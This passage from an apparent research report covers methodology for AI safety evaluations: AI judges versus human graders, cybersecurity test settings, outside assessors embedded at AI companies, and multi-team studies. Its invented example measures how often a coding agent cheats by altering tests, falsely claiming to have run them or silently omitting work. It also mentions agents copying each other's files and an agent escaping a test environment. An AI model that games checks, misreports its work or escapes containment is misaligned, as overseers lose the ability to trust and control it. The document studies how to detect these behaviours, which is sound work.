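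Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the third exercise, Japan's percentages for one agent in English imply these numbers of passes:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a planted harmful instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but vague or easily mishandled request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
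| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was much too lenient on harmful requests and much too strict on planted instructions. But it and the human graders both passed 56% of the tasks, so comparing only the totals would make the judge seem like a good substitute for people.

The human grades are also an imperfect standard. Graders disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A second AI judge added little independent evidence. In the third exercise, both AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages and stricter in Mandarin, which suggests that their errors were correlated.

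### Test settings in the cybersecurity strand

In the cybersecurity strand, the British, EU and Australian teams tested two open models, called E and F, on 119 practice problems in closed environments. They started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. This resembles a multiverse analysis with the work divided among several institutes. Seah and colleagues report scores by model and problem set, not by institute, so the results show how the settings affected scores but not how the teams did.

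| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Limit on tokens (pieces of text) per attempt | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two versions with added guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | One of the main tools removed | No significant effect; agents usually found another way |
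| Temperature (randomness of responses) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | One model got worse at high settings; the other hardly changed |

The choice of problem set affected the results more than any of these settings did. The models solved most of the problems in the easier set but only about a tenth of those in the harder set.

Ten attempts added little precision over five, but the way testers score the attempts can greatly change the result. On the easier set, Model E solved 49% of the problems in some attempts but not others, and the figure for Model F was 57%. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an average score of 30%, but a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Two institutes with identical logs could therefore report very different levels of capability if one used the average and the other counted any problem solved at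 least once.

The finding on prompts seems to conflict with the pilot, where prompting probably contributed much of the nine-point gap in reading scores. But the American team in the pilot changed several things at once and tuned its prompt to the test. The cybersecurity teams tried only two modest changes, and average scores still fell somewhat, with Model E's dropping from 67.5% to about 62% on the easier set. Changing one setting at a time probably understates the differences between teams that each design a whole test.

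The report also contradicts itself on temperature. In its detailed results, Model E gets worse at high temperatures, and its average score on the easier set falls by 39% across the temperature range. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary name Model F instead. The detailed results are more credible, so anyone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model. They include the scores and a likely reason: Model F had other settings that limited its randomness.

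Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other institutes that ran the same task in the same environment would encounter the same fault.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies now let selected outside testers other than government institutes work with confidential information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR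 assesses risks from Anthropic's models and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, in November, shows what this access can add. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On one capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. Outsiders cannot easily test other choices because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found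 most informative.

METR also rechecked Anthropic's public statement from August that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Although both descriptions fit the number, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

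OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The assessors have different specialities. For example, Apollo Research tested an OpenAI model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

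### Whether separate scopes provide replication

Four assessors with separate scopes cover more risks, but only one team studies each question. If Apollo Research found little deception and METR found that a model could work alone for days, neither result would confirm or contradict the other. With one answer per question, nobody can calculate how much the answers would vary between teams.

METR's presence at both companies does not solve this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined several developers' most capable internal models, and the developers approved what confidential information it could disclose. Using one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but any weakness in METR's methods would affect every comparison.

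Several teams can try a wider range of tests than one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single research team can explore every useful way to design such tests. OpenAI describes its earlier outside assessments as open-ended work in which teams used their own methods. If two assessors looked for deception, one by watching a model's behaviour and the other by studying its internal workings, their agreement would be stronger evidence than matching results from two runs of the same test. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the two methods measure slightly different things.

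METR's recalculation of Anthropic's figure is closer to replication, since two organisations analysed the same data. But METR had already seen Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic had chosen which indicators to collect.

AI developers partly determine whether assessors' scopes overlap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They recommend that auditors set their own criteria and make their procedures reproducible where feasible. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from stronger rights for assessors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

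OpenAI could get some replication by giving two of its four assessors one question in common, with the same access, and having each submit an answer before seeing the other's. Two answers would give only a rough idea of how much answers vary, but if they differed widely, readers would know not to rely on either one alone.

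## How to design a multi-team study of an AI safety question

Measuring how much independent teams disagree about an AI model, and finding out why, takes more planning than giving two outside assessors the same question, which would show only whether they disagree. The 2021 guidance by Aczel and colleagues lists ten practices for such studies, from recruiting analysts to publishing their work, and most of them apply to AI safety unchanged. None of the ten covers planting cases with known answers or releasing data in stages, two steps supported mainly by newer work.

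Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software and wants to stop having people check each result. It asks five outside teams how often the agent cheats, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. All five judge the same 2,000 transcripts, each recording what the agent did on one task. This example and its numbers are invented.

### Starting from a decision

The company will stop checking only if the teams find that the agent cheats on fewer than 5% of tasks. The study is worth paying for because some plausible findings would change that decision. Aczel and colleagues likewise think the case for multi-analyst work is strongest when results affect medical practice or policy.

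The number of teams to recruit also depends on the study's purpose. According to the guidance, one extra analyst or a handful may be enough to check whether others reach the same conclusion. Measuring how much teams' answers vary takes many more. If five teams' answers have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 5.7 points. With twenty teams and the same standard deviation, it would run from 1.5 to 2.9 points.

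### Fixing the estimand and the verdict rule

Left to choose their own definitions, the five teams might report these results:

| Team | What it counts as cheating | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering or disabling a test | 1.8% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| 2 | Also writing code that works only on the tests | 2.6% | 1.9% to 3.3% |
| 3 | Also claiming to have run a test when it had not | 3.7% | 2.9% to 4.5% |
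| 4 | Also leaving out part of the task without saying so | 4.9% | 4.0% to 5.8% |
| 5 | Any shortcut the user would probably object to | 7.0% | 5.9% to 8.1% |

These teams agree about what the agent did but disagree about what to call it. Most of the differences between their results would disappear if the study gave them a written estimand, such as "the share of tasks on which the agent does at least one of the first three things in this list".

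Real analyses can depend just as heavily on one definition. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 AI agents estimate how trading in an American share fund had changed from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in their answers. For that reason, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gave every agent a fixed estimand, so that remaining differences would come from method.

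Organisers should also publish the verdict rule in advance. Four of the five teams clear the agent if the rule is "the estimate is below 5%", but only three do if it is "the whole 95% interval is below 5%". A company that saw the table first could pick the rule it preferred. Organisers should apply the rule to the estimates themselves, because a prompt from Alizadeh and colleagues easily changed one agent's verdicts. Aczel and colleagues also advise organisers to register how they will process the teams' results, which stops them from adjusting the summary to suit the answers.

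### Keeping teams apart

The guidance suggests ways to keep teams independent until all have submitted a first report. If one team asks a question, every team should get the answer, for example on a shared web page. When it submits its report, each team should confirm that it did not cooperate with another team.

Analysts who are not kept separate may copy each other, as AI agents did in trial runs for *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Agents found and copied other agents' files, so the researchers put each agent in its own closed environment. The 150 agents first worked alone, then revised their work after written reviews by other AI agents, and again after reading the five top-rated reports. The reviews barely changed the spread of results. Reading the top-rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but mostly because the agents imitated those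 reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

A team may have good reason to copy another, since the other team's report can reveal a real mistake. But Aczel and colleagues warn that analysts may also lose confidence in sound work when a more senior colleague has done something different. They suggest first showing teams one another's methods without names or results. Even if teams later revise their answers, their first answers are the measure of independent disagreement.

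### Planting cases with known answers

Nobody knows how often the agent cheated, so organisers can't tell from the spread of answers which team is closest. They can test how accurate the teams are by mixing in transcripts whose answers they already know.

The planted set should include honest transcripts as well as cheating ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recommend reporting an auditor's false-flag rate, the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, alongside its ability to find faults. With both numbers, organisers can correct a team's estimate:

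corrected rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a team reports a cheating rate of 5.1%, catches 80% of the planted cheating and flags 2% of the planted honest work. Its corrected rate is (5.1 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 4.0%. The correction moves the team's estimate from above the company's 5% limit to below it.

Honest transcripts matter most when cheating is rare, because even a small false-flag rate then produces many false alarms. With 100 planted honest transcripts, the standard error on a 2% false-flag rate is 1.4 points, which is too large to be useful here. With 1,000, it falls to 0.44 points.

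Planted cases also reveal shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure AI judges' accuracy and shared errors. In Kohli's tests of AI judges, the estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. The answer key doesn't have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference answers, the measured correlation between judges' errors rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

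Planting cases has two weaknesses. Organisers can plant only the kinds of cheating they can think of, so teams may catch a larger share of planted cases than of real ones. The answer key also depends on the organisers' definition of cheating. If a planted case counts as cheating under team 5's definition but not under team 1's, it tests whether team 1 agrees with the organisers, so organisers should plant only cases that every team would classify the same way under its own definition.

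### Releasing data in stages

Organisers can find where the teams' disagreement comes from by fixing one more part of the analysis at each stage, as the study of work permits for immigrants did with its instructions. The five teams would first get only the raw transcripts and the question, then a written definition of cheating, and finally a list of suspicious passages to judge.

Suppose the standard deviation of the teams' answers falls from 2 points to 0.8 and then to 0.3, so the variance falls from 4 to 0.64 and then to 0.09. Differences in definition then account for 84% of the original variance, differences in which passages the teams noticed for 14%, and differences in how they judged the same passage for 2%. The company would learn that a better definition would reduce disagreement more than more careful reading would.

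Each stage needs new transcripts, or teams will remember their earlier judgments. Teams also have to submit one stage before they see the next. The re-analysts in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* submitted their first conclusion before receiving the second task and could not change it afterwards. Practice alone may bring teams' judgments closer together, so a larger study could have some teams start at a later stage. Another solution is to use AI agents, since organisers can start new ones with no memory of the earlier stages.

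If a study's method is already written down, agents can also show how much it leaves for analysts to decide, as in the soccer test in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. If the agents' answers vary widely, the method probably left out choices it should have specified.

### Publishing every answer

Aczel and colleagues recommend publishing the code, results and conclusions of every analysis that its team has not withdrawn. Organisers should also report which analyses they excluded and why, and how many teams dropped out. They can ask teams to record the options they rejected, which would show whether team 1 considered team 5's definition.

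Teams should also publish their judgments on individual transcripts, to help readers calculate sampling error correctly. Five teams judging 2,000 transcripts produce 10,000 judgments. Treating these as independent gives a sampling error of 0.20 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.44 because there are only 2,000 transcripts. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, counting every judge's vote separately made a difference look statistically significant when an analysis by item did not.

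Some transcripts may contain dangerous or confidential details. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The full table of estimates reveals no secrets, so it can usually go in the public version.

### What the average gains from more teams

Suppose that under the definition the company has in mind, the agent's true rate of cheating is 4%. The teams' definitions scatter around that one with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two kinds of error affect the average of their answers:

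(error of the average)² = p(1 − p)/n + s²/k

Here p is the true rate, n the number of transcripts, s the standard deviation of the teams' definitions and k the number of teams. The first term is sampling error. With 2,000 transcripts it is 0.44 points before squaring, and extra teams cannot reduce it because they all read the same transcripts. The second term shrinks with more teams. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) states that in many-analyst studies generally, variation between analysts falls with the square root of their number.

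| Design | Typical error of the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5 teams, 2,000 transcripts | 1.00 |
| 5 teams, 4,000 transcripts | 0.95 |
| 10 teams, 2,000 transcripts | 0.77 |
| 5 teams, 2,000 transcripts, definitions differ by only 0.5 points | 0.49 |

When teams use different definitions, those differences cause most of the error, so agreeing on a common definition helps most. Doubling the number of teams helps less, and doubling the number of transcripts hardly helps. Once the teams share a definition, doubling the transcripts would cut the error from 0.49 to 0.38, while doubling the teams would cut it only to 0.47.

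If a company hired only one team, the team would typically be off by about 2 points but would report a margin of only about 0.9 points either way, and the company would have no way to see the rest of the uncertainty.

The calculation assumes that the teams choose their definitions independently. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* notes that analysts' estimates are not independent, which makes it hard to calculate the uncertainty of their average. If the teams' deviations from the company's definition had a correlation of 0.4, the error for five teams would rise from 1.0 to 1.5 points, and using ten teams would reduce it only to 1.4. The expected spread between teams would also shrink from 2 points to about 1.5, which would make the average look more trustworthy even though it was less accurate.

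Averaging the teams' answers also assumes that the company's definition lies in the middle of the teams' definitions. If the company cares only about tests that the agent alters or disables, team 1's answer of 1.8% is the relevant one, and the five-team average of 4.0% is far too high. Adding teams would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't measure what the company needs to know.

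### Shared money, access and data

Teams can make the same errors even if they never speak to one another. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls it, whether it shares models or tools with the system it audits, and whether someone could have altered its evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a team with independent funding and its own tools still gets a 1 if it relies on logs that the audited company controls.

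The first issue in the invented study is funding, because the company pays all five teams and each may want to be hired again. If this biases all their results downward, the spread between the results will not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. They also call for ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. For instance, a foundation or regulator could pay the five teams, though the company would still control their access.

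The company also supplies the transcripts. If it left out failed or embarrassing runs, all five teams would underestimate the problem. The organisers should therefore draw the sample at random from the complete logs and record what the logs leave out. Even authentic logs may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the software's size limit. If long transcripts were cut off in the same way, no team could find cheating in the missing part.

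Their paper also gives a formula for the chance that two auditors both miss a fault. If they miss it with probabilities a and b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Two auditors who each miss 20% of faults would both miss the same 4% of them if their misses were independent, and 12% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model of this kind to estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values, and nobody has yet measured the correlations for real audits.

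Separate funding, data and tools would not make the teams fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Shared models are a particular concern if the teams use AI to read the transcripts. Kohli's May 2026 paper tested nine AI judges on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, and found them equivalent to 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges. The nine models came from seven families, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same questions, assuming that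 the annotators are interchangeable.

Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so the benefit of adding a family probably depends on the task.

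These results come from short classification tasks, and judging a long transcript may produce different errors. The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. An organiser may therefore want one panel to get the best single answer and a different one to measure how far judges disagree.

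### Questions that suit the design

The design works best when teams can study the same fixed record and are likely to disagree about definitions or methods. Suitable questions include whether transcripts show cheating, whether a completed trial shows that AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and whether test scores show that progress is speeding up. The design is less suited to questions that data cannot settle, such as how much risk is acceptable, and to events that have not happened yet, which are better studied with forecasting tournaments.

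A multi-team study is harder to run when the data are secret. Aczel and colleagues suggest giving analysts simulated data and running their code on the real data afterwards. This suits tables of numbers better than transcripts, because simulated transcripts may lack the strange behaviour that the teams need to notice. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* recommends a multiverse analysis when nobody outside the company can see the data. The company would then decide which analysis options are reasonable, so an outside group should at least approve the list beforehand. Brundage and colleagues describe a third approach, in which a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

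Human teams are also slow to assemble. Of the 1,141 researchers who volunteered for the study of 100 published claims, 459 completed an analysis in time, and the organisers needed several rounds of recruitment. A company that must decide within a week whether to release a model cannot wait for recruitment, but it could keep teams under contract, with the definitions and verdict rules agreed in advance.

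The design is wrong for a search for flaws. Suppose four teams find no way for an agent to escape its test environment and the fifth finds one. The agent can escape, so the organisers should not report this as the view of 20% of teams. They should ask another team to reproduce the escape and then act on it. More teams are still useful because they raise the chance that at least one finds the flaw. If five teams search independently and each has a 30% chance of finding it, that chance is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Teams with different methods are especially valuable because they are less likely to all miss the same flaw.

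### AI analysts as a cheaper substitute

The study of 100 claims paid $100 per re-analysis to those who met its funding deadline, and $10 per review. At $100 each, its 504 re-analyses would have cost about $50,000. Participants also became co-authors, so their work was worth more than the fee. By comparison, the 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* completed all three rounds in about 25 hours for $1,558, or about $10 per agent.

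The agents tried fewer methods than the human teams in the original finance study. All 150 fitted a trend line with the same basic technique, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The agents may have done this partly because they were asked for an average change per year.

The choice of model also affected how much the agents disagreed. When the researchers repeated the first round with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range of the volume estimates was 1.7 points among the Codex agents and 10.7 among the Claude agents, so a study that used only Codex would have found much less disagreement.

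*When AI Analysts Disagree* therefore proposes dividing the work differently. One agent lists the reasonable analysis choices, a second rejects invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the code. Running this process on ten published papers cost between $28 and $96 per paper. The checks flagged five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and the agents fixed or rebutted all five before reporting. The weakness is that the agents cannot test a method that none of them thinks of.

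For the company in the example, a design that uses both human teams and AI agents would probably be best. AI agents could do a trial run first to reveal which parts of the definition are unclear. People would then settle the definition and judge the planted cases alongside the AI judges, which would show whether the AI judges are accurate enough to use. The published table should list the AI results separately, because many runs of one model shouldn't be counted as many independent teams.

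Such a design could also save reading time. At five minutes each, 2,000 transcripts would take one person about 167 hours. AI judges could read them all, while people read every transcript that any judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. If people found no cheating in a sample of 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain it. If the limit is 5%, an error of that size is acceptable when the estimate is 2%, but not when it is 4.5%.
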